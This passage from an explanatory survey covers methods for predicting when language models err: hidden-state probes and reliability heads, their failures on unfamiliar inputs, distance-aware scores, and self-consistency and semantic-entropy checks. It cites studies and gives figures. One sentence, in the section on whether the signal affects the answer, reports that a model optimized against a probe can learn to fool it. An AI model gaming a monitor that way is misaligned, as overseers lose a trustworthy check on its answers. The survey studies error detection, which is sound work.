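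The new test therefore used only the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion. On the first set of 599 puzzles, a head on the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.758, while a baseline using the probabilities of the tokens written so far had only 0.515. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder puzzles and added six facts about each puzzle to the baseline, including the puzzle's length and the number of proof steps. The table shows the results on puzzles kept out of training.

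| Predictor | AUROC across puzzles | Right answer scored higher, same puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and puzzle facts | 0.681 | 52% |
| Hidden states | 0.683 | 74% |
| Both | 0.734 | 69% |

Across puzzles, the hidden states did no better than the baseline. Adding them to the baseline raised the AUROC by 0.053, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so the true gain could be zero. But the hidden states did separate right and wrong answers to the same puzzle, which differences in puzzle difficulty cannot explain. That result comes from 73 pairs, with an interval from 64% to 83%.

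The head may have been detecting how early an answer reaches its conclusion, rather than whether it is correct. Kirin looked at all 237 pairs in the second set and found that the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner in 78% of them. The head scored the right answer higher in 76% of those pairs, but in only 52% of the others. Picking the right answer also didn't require the hidden states, since a classifier based on word frequencies in the prompt and the same 48 tokens did so in 75% of the held-out pairs. The head's results were 53% on school maths and 57% on a sister model, neither clearly better than chance.

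Kirin also found a mistake that could affect other studies. The earlier combined predictor compressed the hidden states and the surface features together. The few surface features had almost no weight among the 24,576 hidden-state numbers, so the predictor barely used them.

### Can an outsider predict the errors as well?

A question that is hard for one model is often hard for another. If a head mostly reads difficulty, a predictor built on a different model should predict correctness about as well as one built on the model that gave the answer.

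Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generalized Correctness Models* by fine-tuning two language models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to its greater knowledge of the subjects. When they saw only the questions, neither had an advantage in predicting its own success. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for Qwen.

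Those two figures alone are weak evidence. Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would have been about as accurate. But Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern in other model families and in predictors they hadn't trained.

They then built a general predictor by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models. It predicted Qwen3-8B's errors with an AUROC of 0.867, while a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own answers scored 0.835. The general predictor had about eight times as many training examples, which may explain some of its lead. It also scored 0.876 on Phi-3-mini, whose model family was not in its training data, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers. Xiao and colleagues conclude that predicting correctness is a skill learned from past results and does not rely on introspection, meaning a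 model's access to its own internal states.

The general predictor seems to work largely by judging the answers with its own knowledge. Its accuracy rose by 7 percentage points when it was given the model's chosen option as well as the question, and rose again when it was given the full wording. It transferred less well to a new kind of question than to a new model. On trivia, it ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on trivia, but its expected calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for that predictor. Recalibrating the general predictor on 5% of the trivia data reduced the error to 0.031.

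In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that a model's hidden states contain information unavailable to an outside observer. They trained linear probes to predict, from the hidden state at the end of a question, whether a particular model would answer correctly. Some probes used that model's own hidden states, and others used those of a different model given the same question. The experiments covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On the full test sets, probes that used the model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage.

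Ashuach and colleagues suspected that a model's own hidden states predict its errors better than another model's do, but that agreement between the models was hiding the difference. On factual questions, any two of the models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time, so a probe on Gemma's hidden states can predict Llama's errors fairly well just by predicting Gemma's. They kept the same probes but tested them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own hidden states then predicted its errors better than another model's did in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of factual questions. The advantage was small, ranging from 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers, when they added a 32-billion-parameter model to the comparison. On maths there was no advantage, even on the questions where the models disagreed.

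This test may exaggerate the advantage. When Gemma is right and Llama is wrong, any sign of Gemma's success in Gemma's hidden states pushes a probe on those states towards the wrong prediction for Llama. But this can happen only if the hidden states contain information specific to Gemma's own success, which is what Ashuach and colleagues set out to show. The advantage also grew in deeper layers, which they take as a sign that it comes from each model's recall of facts.

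These findings are consistent with those of Xiao and colleagues. Models mostly fail on the same questions, so another model can predict most of a model's errors. Using the model's own hidden states improves these predictions a little on factual questions.

### Negated statements

The controls above deal with features of the question, but a head can also respond to a feature of the answer instead of its correctness. For example, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier of true and false statements on LLaMA 30B, an early model from Meta. The classifier labelled 81% to 83% of plain scientific statements correctly, depending on the layer. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy was 37% to 41%, worse than guessing.

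Levinstein and Herrmann then added the plain versions of the scientific statements to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the classifier had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, a classifier that detects whether "earth" and "orbits the sun" belong together would be right about plain statements but wrong about negated ones.

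*Truth is Universal* offers an explanation in which the model does represent truth, but a probe trained only on plain statements picks up something else as well. It approximates the hidden state for a statement as

h ≈ μ + τg + τps,

where μ is the average hidden state for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is a general truth direction, and s is a direction whose meaning flips when the statement is negated.

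In plain statements, true and false differ along g + s, so that is roughly the direction a probe learns. In negated statements, they differ along g − s. The probe's scores for true and false negated statements are then separated by an amount proportional to

(g + s)·(g − s) = |g|² − |s|².

If s is longer than g, this is negative and the probe scores false negated statements above true ones. Training on both plain and negated statements can isolate g, which separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98.

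The layer determines which direction is stronger. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on plain statements about cities at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, the probe was nearly perfect on plain statements but ranked negated ones almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC close to 0. In the middle layers, it worked well on both.

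That doesn't explain the original failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model. The model's training may matter more. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. In *Represented but misread* (2026), a probe trained on simple statements ranked negated ones backwards in two models that had only been pre-trained. The ranking was correct after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses. Levinstein and Herrmann's model, LLaMA 30B, had not had this fine-tuning either. Other probes could separate true negated statements from false ones perfectly even in the two pre-trained models, so the information was there and the first probe had picked up something else.

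Negation is therefore a weaker objection than it first seemed, but it exposed a general problem. A head trained on one kind of answer can learn a shortcut that its test set doesn't reveal, and adding negated examples removes only that shortcut.

### Does the signal affect the answer?

Even a signal that tracks correctness closely may play no part in producing the answer. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports on linear heads trained on hidden states from models that solved maths problems step by step. For Qwen2.5-3B, a head that read only the first step had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a word-frequency classifier on the text of that step. Yuan, Su and colleagues, who wrote the paper, argue that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it reflects how well the reasoning is going but can't be used to change the reasoning.

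Another test compared right and wrong answers to the same problem. On 18 problems that Qwen2.5-3B solved in some attempts but not others, the head's average predicted probability of error was 0.48 for wrong attempts and 0.28 for right ones. For Qwen2.5-14B the gap was only 0.05. For a model trained for long reasoning, the average was slightly higher for right attempts than for wrong ones, though this result was based on just 14 problems.

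Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to improve Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They call all four of their attempts failures:

- Subtracting the head's error direction from the hidden states raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and the strongest version lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6.
- Using the head to pick one of 12 answers gave 62% accuracy on the smaller model, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer.
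- Asking the model to try again lowered accuracy by 3 points, and even when it retried only answers known to be wrong, the gain was 1 point.
- Blending in hidden states from a successful attempt in equal parts reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to zero.

These results don't settle whether the signal is causal. Picking among finished answers and asking for a retry leave the model's internal computation unchanged, so neither can test this. The poor result from picking answers suggests that the head is weak at comparing answers to the same problem. Blending in hidden states from another attempt does change the computation, but those states may not fit the surrounding text, which could ruin the output whether or not the error signal matters. Subtracting the error direction on problems with mixed results raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, which, unlike the other results,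 suggests that the signal is causal. But those percentages match a test of only 15 problems, where two more correct answers would explain the rise.

A better test changes the hidden states slightly along the head's direction and compares the effect with that of an equally large change in a random direction. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction, and none consistently improved the looped model's answers. One, trained by rewarding success, did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks. These tests were also small, and Kirin cites work by Sun and colleagues (2026) in which steering did improve results on long problems.

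A head can flag errors whether or not its signal affects the answer. This distinction matters more if developers want to use the head's score as a training reward. Kirin warns that a model optimized against a probe can learn to fool it, so the model's scores could rise without its answers improving.

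## What happens to a reliability head on unfamiliar inputs?

A reliability head is a trained model, so it can fail on inputs unlike its training examples. It also reads the hidden states of the model it checks, so an input that disrupts the model's processing also changes the head's input. The two are therefore likely to fail together. Suppose a system receives 900 familiar questions and 100 unfamiliar ones. On the familiar questions, the model is wrong 10% of the time and the head catches 80% of the errors. On the unfamiliar ones, the model is wrong 60% of the time and the head catches only 20% of the errors. The head misses 66 errors in total, 48 of them on the unfamiliar questions. A test on familiar questions alone would not reveal the higher error rate or the lower catch rate on unfamiliar ones.

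A head's score also doesn't drift towards 0.5 when the head is out of its depth. Suppose a hidden state moves away from a training example h₀ in some direction u, so that h = h₀ + tu. A linear probe's total is then

w·h + b = (w·h₀ + b) + t(w·u).

As t grows, the estimated probability of being correct approaches 1 if w·u is positive and 0 if it is negative. A linear probe can therefore give its most extreme scores to hidden states that are very different from those in its training set.

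Gnosis kept most of its ranking accuracy when Ghasemabadi and Niu moved it to larger models in the same family, but they still used the same kind of questions, and new kinds are a harder test.

### Accuracy near the training data, consistency further away

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, found that heads use one signal on familiar questions and another on unfamiliar ones. They trained heads for ten open-weight language models, all small enough to run on a single data-centre GPU. The models answered five sets of multiple-choice questions without reasoning first: science questions with four or ten options, medical exam questions with four, and computer-generated arithmetic with four or ten. Yax and colleagues kept whole topics out of training. For example, the medical heads trained on 18 subjects, such as surgery and psychiatry, and the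 test questions came from ophthalmology, physiology and skin disease.

They compared each head's score with two properties of the model's answer. Accuracy here means the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Output consistency measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

consistency = 1 − H / log M, where H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ.

M is the number of options and pⱼ is the probability the model gives option j. Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when it puts all of it on one option. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if another option is.

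Each head consisted of a linear probe and a set of adapters in the language model, trained together to predict the accuracy of the model's answer before it was given. The adapted copy can no longer answer questions, so a system would also need the original model.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy on the held-out topics (r = 0.04, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). The trained heads reached 0.73. The two figures differ in how confidence was measured as well as in training, because the first comes from asking the model for a percentage and the second from a trained numerical output. Consistency would have been a more demanding baseline, since anyone who can read the option probabilities can compute it without training.

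The table shows what the head for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had learned to follow.

| Test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, new subjects | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, new type of problem | 0.99 | 0.84 |

When the head's score is plotted against accuracy, with one point per medical question, the points form a U. A perfect head would put them all on a rising diagonal. On the right, the model almost always answers correctly and the head's scores are high. In the middle, the model divides its probability between options and the scores are low. On the left, accuracy is close to zero, but many of the scores are high again. These are questions on which the model puts nearly all its probability on one wrong option.

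Consistency is also high at both ends. The head never predicted an accuracy below 25%, although the model did worse than that on many questions. We would expect this from a score that does not depend on which option is right, because its lowest value corresponds to an even spread over four options, which gives the correct one 25%.

A head that tracks the model's consistency is still useful, since a competent model's consistent answers are mostly right. But on new topics, the head will miss many cases where the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer.

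On arithmetic the pattern was reversed, and the head followed accuracy almost perfectly. Yax and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test questions. The test problems were multiplications by a one-digit number, and the training set contained harder multiplications as well as easy additions and subtractions. To support this explanation, they tested every head on all five question sets. Heads trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Heads trained on science or medicine followed consistency everywhere, including on arithmetic, so testing on arithmetic is not enough to make a head follow accuracy.

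Another possible reason for the near-perfect result is that training on 108,000 arithmetic problems taught the adapters some arithmetic. A head needs some information about which option is right to predict an accuracy near zero for a confidently wrong answer, and the adapters could have learned enough to provide it.

Yax and colleagues also measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was from the training data. They used an embedding model, which represents similar texts as similar vectors, and averaged each question's distance to its 100 nearest training questions. The further a question was from the training data, the closer the head's score was to the model's consistency, relative to its accuracy (r = 0.49). Distance therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation, and some of that may come from other differences between the subjects.

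The result also depends on which layer the head reads. When Yax and colleagues moved the head from the last layer to the middle of the network, its average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. The middle-layer head followed consistency on nearly all kinds of question, and the correlation with distance almost disappeared (r = 0.07). This rules out one simple explanation for the main finding, that the head was just copying the option probabilities from the end of the network.

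The heads learned to follow consistency early in training. The science and medical heads later matched accuracy almost perfectly on their training questions, but still followed consistency on the held-out topics. Yax and colleagues compare this later learning to an outside observer learning from the model's past results. This fits the conclusion of Xiao's group that much of the ability to predict correctness comes from such results.

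### New programming languages and new benchmarks

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that error detectors trained on one task did not transfer well to others. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) examined transfer for computer code, where they could change the programming language without changing the kind of problem. They also tested transfer between LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical tasks that use software libraries.

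Two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote up to ten programs each per problem. Each model then judged whether its own programs were correct, answering "yes" or "no" for each one, and automatic tests supplied the true labels. Campos and colleagues tried to predict both whether the program was correct and whether the model's verdict on it was correct. These can differ, since a model that rejects a faulty program has given a correct verdict on an incorrect program. The models' verdicts were only 57% to 74% accurate when correct and incorrect programs were given equal total weight.

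The simplest predictor was confidence, the probability that the model gave to its verdict or to "yes". The second was an ordinary linear probe. The third, LAT, used a direction that separated passing from failing programs written for the same problem. The fourth was a "value probe", which read only the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict. To find this part, Campos and colleagues searched for six directions along which copying the hidden state from one program's run into another's made the second run give the first run's verdict. The value probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state's coordinates along those six directions.

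The table gives AUROC for Qwen3-Coder. The first figure in each cell is for a predictor trained on the same language or benchmark as the test programs, and the second is for a predictor trained on a different one. The language column averages over Python, C++ and Java.

| Target and signal | Change of language | Tested on BigCodeBench | Tested on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict: confidence | 0.64 → 0.64 | 0.56 → 0.55 | 0.67 → 0.67 |
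| Verdict: linear probe | 0.76 → 0.67 | 0.64 → 0.48 | 0.70 → 0.52 |
| Verdict: value probe | 0.76 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.49 | 0.74 → 0.70 |
| Program: confidence | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.65 → 0.65 | 0.82 → 0.82 |
| Program: linear probe | 0.88 → 0.79 | 0.69 → 0.66 | 0.84 → 0.70 |
| Program: LAT | 0.81 → 0.80 | 0.59 → 0.58 | 0.84 → 0.73 |
| Program: value probe | 0.86 → 0.81 | 0.66 → 0.64 | 0.84 → 0.82 |

Confidence performs about the same on unfamiliar inputs because the labels are used only to set its temperature. The linear probe did much better than confidence on familiar languages but lost most of that lead on new ones. When predicting verdicts, the probe fell to chance level on a new benchmark. The drop was even larger on gpt-oss, where a verdict probe tested on LiveCodeBench scored 0.83 when trained on that benchmark and 0.48 when trained on BigCodeBench.

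On Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, the value probe held up better than the other methods when the language changed, leading the best of them by an average of 0.04. Probes on six random directions scored only 0.48 to 0.61, so the value probe's small size does not explain its lead. The probe had no such advantage on gpt-oss. The directions that most reliably controlled gpt-oss's verdict were no better than random ones at predicting whether the verdict was right, so a signal can determine a model's answer without containing much information about whether it is correct.

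Predictions of program correctness degraded less when the benchmark changed, but mostly because the predictors detected difficult problems. When the language changed, their AUROC was 0.67 to 0.81 across all programs but only 0.58 to 0.64 when comparing programs for the same problem. On Qwen3-Coder, a probe that read the prompt before any code was written scored 0.89 on familiar languages, as high as one that read the finished program. This is another reason to suspect that Di Cicco's head, which also read only the prompt, partly detects difficulty.

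Campos and colleagues also tried EigenScore, which measures how much the model's hidden states vary across several programs for the same problem. It uses no labels, so it has no training data that a shift in inputs could make outdated. For Qwen3-Coder, its predictions of which LiveCodeBench problems the model would mostly solve were near chance (0.50), while confidence averaged over the same programs scored 0.88. On BigCodeBench, the two scored about the same.

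### From synthetic to real data

Some developers train heads on synthetic data because a simulator can produce any number of labelled examples. Real data may then be unfamiliar to the head. *FoMo-X* (Klüttermann, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) added heads to FoMo-0D, a network that detects outliers in tables of numbers. Both the detector and the heads learned from synthetic datasets drawn from random mixtures of bell-shaped distributions.

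One head predicted the detector's AUROC on a whole dataset. If it worked, users could judge whether to trust the detector on their data without needing labels. On artificial datasets, the predicted and true values had a rank correlation of about 0.95, so the head ranked the datasets almost correctly. On real datasets, the correlation was −0.01, so the predictions were essentially unrelated to the true values. Another head predicted the best threshold for flagging outliers. Its correlation fell from 0.95 on artificial datasets to 0.60 on real ones, where its thresholds were usually too low.

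A third head did transfer. It predicted how much the detector's output would vary if random parts of the network were switched off, a common measure of uncertainty. On most of the real datasets, its predictions had a rank correlation of at least 0.90 with the measured variation. Klüttermann and colleagues suggest that properties of single samples are easier to learn than properties of whole datasets. Another difference is that the variation depends only on the detector and its input, while the AUROC and the best threshold also depend on which samples are truly outliers. Similarly, the heads trained by Yax and colleagues followed the model's consistency on new topics more closely than its accuracy.

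A fourth head gives some support to the first explanation. It labels each sample "surely" or "likely" normal, or "surely" or "likely" an outlier, and its training labels did depend on the ground truth. On a real heart-monitoring dataset, 4 of the 688 samples it labeled surely normal were outliers, compared with 20 of the 132 labeled likely normal. However, these labels were most informative on datasets where the detector was already accurate and users least needed a warning.

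High accuracy on synthetic data is therefore weak evidence of high accuracy on real data. *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (Talupula and Sharma, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.99 for the "judgment head" of TCPFN, a model from the company ProfitOps. TCPFN uses time series, such as factory sensor readings, to estimate whether changing one variable would affect another. The judgment head estimates the probability that there is no effect, even if the two variables rise and fall together.

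The 0.99 comes from synthetic data made by the same kind of generator as the training data. Talupula and Sharma say they have not evaluated the head on other causal structures and that it would probably perform worse on them. The head depends heavily on what the generator produces. Until they added cases in which the two variables were unrelated, the head failed to detect missing effects throughout training. They also tested TCPFN on industrial and biological benchmarks, but there they multiplied the head's outputs by the estimated effect size, so those results don't show how accurate the head is by itself.

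### Scores that account for distance

One remedy is to make a score less confident when an input is far from any labelled example. Schmaltz (2026), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, does this by changing the softmax. Where an ordinary softmax raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each class's raw score zᵢ, Schmaltz's version uses a different base and shrinks the exponent:

pᵢ = (2 + q)^(d·zᵢ) / Σ (2 + q)^(d·z_c), with the sum over all classes c.

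The value of q measures how similar a new input is to correctly classified training examples. It is the number of training examples in a row, counting outwards from the nearest, that the model classified correctly and put in the same class as the new input.

d ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how close a new input is to the training data. It is the share of held-out labelled examples that were further from their nearest training example than the new input is from its own. Schmaltz computes this share separately for each class and uses the smallest. If the new input is further from the training data than every held-out example, d is 0 and all classes get the same probability.

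In an invented example, two classes have raw scores of 3 and 1. An ordinary softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.88 regardless of where the input lies. The new version gives the following.

| Position of the input | q | d | Probability of the first class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close, with many matching examples | 8 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Close, but the nearest example doesn't match | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
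| Far away, with many matching examples | 8 | 0.1 | 0.61 |
| Beyond all labelled examples | any | 0 | 0.50 |

Developers could use this method in a reliability head by making the two classes "correct" and "incorrect". In a test close to this, Schmaltz trained a classifier on Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements and tested it on the 245 sentences that a language model generated. Another test used film reviews for training and social media posts for testing. Schmaltz, who works at the company Reexpress AI, reports that the method was more robust on shifted data than existing calibration methods and remained informative on familiar data. Remaining informative matters because a system could avoid accepting wrong answers by rejecting every input.

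A distance check compares the network's hidden states, so it misses an unfamiliar input that the network represents much like its training examples, such as the airplane that a cat-and-dog classifier mistakes for a cat. The method also has to store a representation of every training example and search those representations for each new input.

A Gaussian process, the kind of model with which Qiu and Miikkulainen correct the softmax score, also accounts for distance. In its standard form, it computes the correction m for a new input x, and the uncertainty v of that correction, as

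m(x) = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹r and v(x) = k₀ − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k.

In these formulas, r lists the corrections that the training examples needed, k lists the similarity of x to each training example, and K contains the similarities between the training examples. The similarity of x to itself is k₀, the amount of noise in the training corrections is σ², and I is the identity matrix. With the usual measures of similarity, every entry of k approaches zero as x moves away from the training data. The correction m then approaches zero, and the uncertainty v rises toward its maximum, k₀.

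The corrected score thus falls back to the plain softmax score, which can be very high on unfamiliar inputs, as it was when Hendrycks and Gimpel gave their digit network random noise. A system that uses only the corrected score would miss the warning, so it must also check v.

### Signals that need little or no training

A head that learns less from its labelled examples has less to lose when the inputs change. HeadEntropy, a method from Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, can work with no labelled examples. It measures how widely each attention head spreads its attention. If pⱼ is the share of attention that goes to token j, then

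spread = 1 − Σ pⱼ².

The spread is 0 if all the attention goes to one token and 0.9 if it is divided evenly among ten. The method averages this over tokens and attention heads, and treats a higher average as a sign that the answer is wrong.

The idea behind it is that training sharpens the attention patterns a model uses for things it has learned. Ostmeier and colleagues tested this on copies of a small model, OLMo-2-1B, saved at different stages of training. When the model had just become much better at a trivia question, the spread of its attention on that question had fallen relative to other questions. The difference was statistically clear but tiny, at 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1.

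Across five models and five datasets, HeadEntropy, which is untrained, had an average AUROC of 0.736. A trained hidden-state probe was almost no better outside its training domain, at 0.739, and the best of the other untrained signals averaged 0.685. However, token entropy did better than HeadEntropy on Llama 3.1 8B, and another untrained score did better on Gemma. Training a probe on the separate attention spreads of all the heads helped on familiar domains but not on new ones. Attention can spread over more tokens in a longer text, so HeadEntropy needs the same length controls as a trained head.

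Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, tried to detect whether a passage contains enough information to answer a question. Sufficiency is easier to define than correctness, but it differs from correctness because a model can still misread a passage that contains the answer. They used labels only to compute two averages of the model's hidden states, one over sufficient passages and one over insufficient passages. Subtracting one average from the other gives a fixed direction, and a new passage's score is the dot product of its hidden state with that direction.

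They compared the direction with two trained classifiers on Qwen2.5-7B: a small network that edits the model's hidden states, and a set of adapters. The table shows each method's average share of correct decisions on four question-answering datasets, both after training on the same dataset and after training on a different one.

| Method | Same dataset | Another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed direction | 82.5% | 80.2% |
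| Editing network | 84.2% | 67.8% |
| Adapters | 91.2% | 68.9% |
| Asking the model, no training | 71.3% | 71.3% |

The fixed direction lost 2.3 points on a new dataset, while the two trained classifiers lost about 16 and 22 points and did worse than simply asking the model. The pattern was similar on three other models. The fixed direction is a difference of two averages with no weights to tune, so it is less able to fit details that help only on the training dataset.

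The comparison was somewhat uneven, though, because Luo and colleagues reset the direction's threshold for each new dataset, using the median score of its unlabelled inputs, but didn't adjust the trained classifiers. Some of the classifiers' drop in performance may therefore come from a misplaced threshold rather than worse ranking. Neither classifier was an ordinary linear probe, so the result doesn't show how much performance a logistic regression on the same hidden states would lose.

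The median works as a threshold only because exactly half the passages in each dataset were insufficient. If 100 of 1,000 passages were insufficient, the system would still flag about 500, and at least 400 of those would be false alarms. To use the direction on real data, developers would need at least a rough estimate of what share of passages lack the answer.

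## How do self-consistency checks work, and how accurate are they?

A self-consistency check works on any model that can answer the same question several times, because it doesn't need labelled training examples or access to hidden states.

The system first samples k answers to the same input. A language model picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it assigns, and the temperature setting controls how much these choices vary. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs give almost the same text and comparing them is not useful. Most researchers use temperatures between 0.5 and 1.

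Next, the system decides which answers mean the same thing. It can compare numbers or multiple-choice letters directly, but for free text it usually needs another model to judge the meaning. Finally, it scores the agreement. The simplest score is the share of samples that match the most common answer. If seven of ten samples name Canberra as the capital of Australia, two name Sydney and one names Melbourne, the score is 0.7. As with a reliability head, the system withholds or flags the answer if the score falls below a threshold.

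### Why agreement should go with correctness

Most questions have one right answer and many possible wrong ones. When asked the same question several times, a model should therefore give the same answer if it has learned it and different answers if it is guessing.

Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability p and wrong answer j with probability qⱼ. A second sample matches the first with probability p if the first is right, and with probability qⱼ if the first is wrong answer j. Agreement therefore favours the right answer only if p is greater than every qⱼ.

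This can hold even when the model is usually wrong. Suppose it answers a question correctly 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% evenly over six wrong answers. Another sample then matches a right answer 40% of the time but a wrong one only 10% of the time, and with enough samples the right answer will be the most common. If the other 60% all goes to a single wrong answer, another sample matches that answer 60% of the time, and drawing more samples makes a wrong majority more likely. The check therefore relies on the model's errors on a question being spread out, and it can't detect an error that the model repeats in most or all samples.

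### Majority voting

The name "self-consistency" comes from a method for improving answers rather than flagging bad ones. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted models to reason step by step, sampled 40 solutions to each problem, and kept the most common final answer.

In one problem, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he rode between them. When Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model chose the most likely token at every step, it subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled solutions gave the correct answer of 25. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other calculated that the second stop was at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

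On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. It raised the accuracy of UL2, a much weaker model, only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the average probability that PaLM gave to the solution's tokens. Accuracy was then 74.1%, no better than with equal votes, because PaLM gave nearly the same average probability to all its solutions. Agreement between samples contained information about correctness that those probabilities did not.

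They also found that the share of samples giving the majority answer was strongly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested using low agreement as a sign of low confidence. Their method requires short final answers that a program can extract and compare, so it can't be used on most ordinary writing.

### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, extended the idea to whole passages of text. Their method has the model write N further passages from the same prompt, then compares each sentence of the original with all of them. In the most accurate version, a language model judges whether each further passage supports the sentence. The sentence's score is

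S = (1/N) Σ xₙ,

where xₙ is 0 if passage n supports the sentence, 1 if it does not, and 0.5 if the judge gives no clear verdict. If 15 of 20 passages fail to support a sentence and the other five support it, its score is 0.75, which suggests that the model made it up.

The test used 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Annotators checked all 1,908 sentences and found that about 73% contained false information. The method's area under the precision-recall curve for finding these sentences was 93.4 out of 100, compared with 73.0 for guessing and 87.5 for the best score based on GPT-3's token probabilities. Because false sentences were so common, finding the true ones is a more informative test. On that test, the method's area was 67.1, compared with 27.0 for guessing and 54.0 for the best token-probability score.

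Manakul and colleagues also replaced the 20 further passages with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. The area for finding false sentences hardly changed, at 93.6. The Wikipedia text helped more on the harder task of finding completely false sentences in passages that GPT-3 hadn't invented entirely, where the area was 65.3 with the Wikipedia text and 53.2 with the samples. Comparing samples was therefore a good substitute for an encyclopedia when a passage was mostly invented, but a weaker one when it mixed true and false statements.

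### Semantic entropy

If a model is equally likely to write "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", a measure that compares words will show high uncertainty even though both sentences mean the same thing. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) solved this by measuring how much the answers vary in meaning.

Their method puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A small language model trained to recognise entailment makes this judgement, reading each answer together with the question so that "Paris" can match a full sentence. If P(c) is the probability that an answer falls into group c, the semantic entropy is

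SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), with the sum over all groups.

P(c) can come from adding up the model's probabilities for the answers in a group, or simply from counting samples. Suppose ten samples fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. Then

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings give ln 10 ≈ 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, whether they are all right or all wrong.

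Semantic entropy is calculated for the question as a whole, not for each answer, so in the example it is 0.90 even if the system shows the user the answer that appeared only once. The share of samples that match the displayed answer would then be 0.1, which is a clearer warning.

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, an open-weight model from Meta. On TriviaQA, ten samples fell into an average of 1.89 groups when the model's answer was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83, and just counting the groups gave 0.79. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage it is given, the figures were 0.77 and 0.66. These results may be too high because the researchers graded answers with ROUGE, which inflated semantic entropy's AUROC in one of the tests by Janiak's group. However, Kuhn and colleagues report that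 other ways of matching answers to the reference gave similar results.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, reports a later, larger test. It used six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, five question sets, and ten samples per question. The table shows the average AUROC over all 30 combinations of model and question set.

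| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Entropy over exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Asking the model, P(True) | 0.698 |
| Linear probe on the final hidden state | 0.687 |

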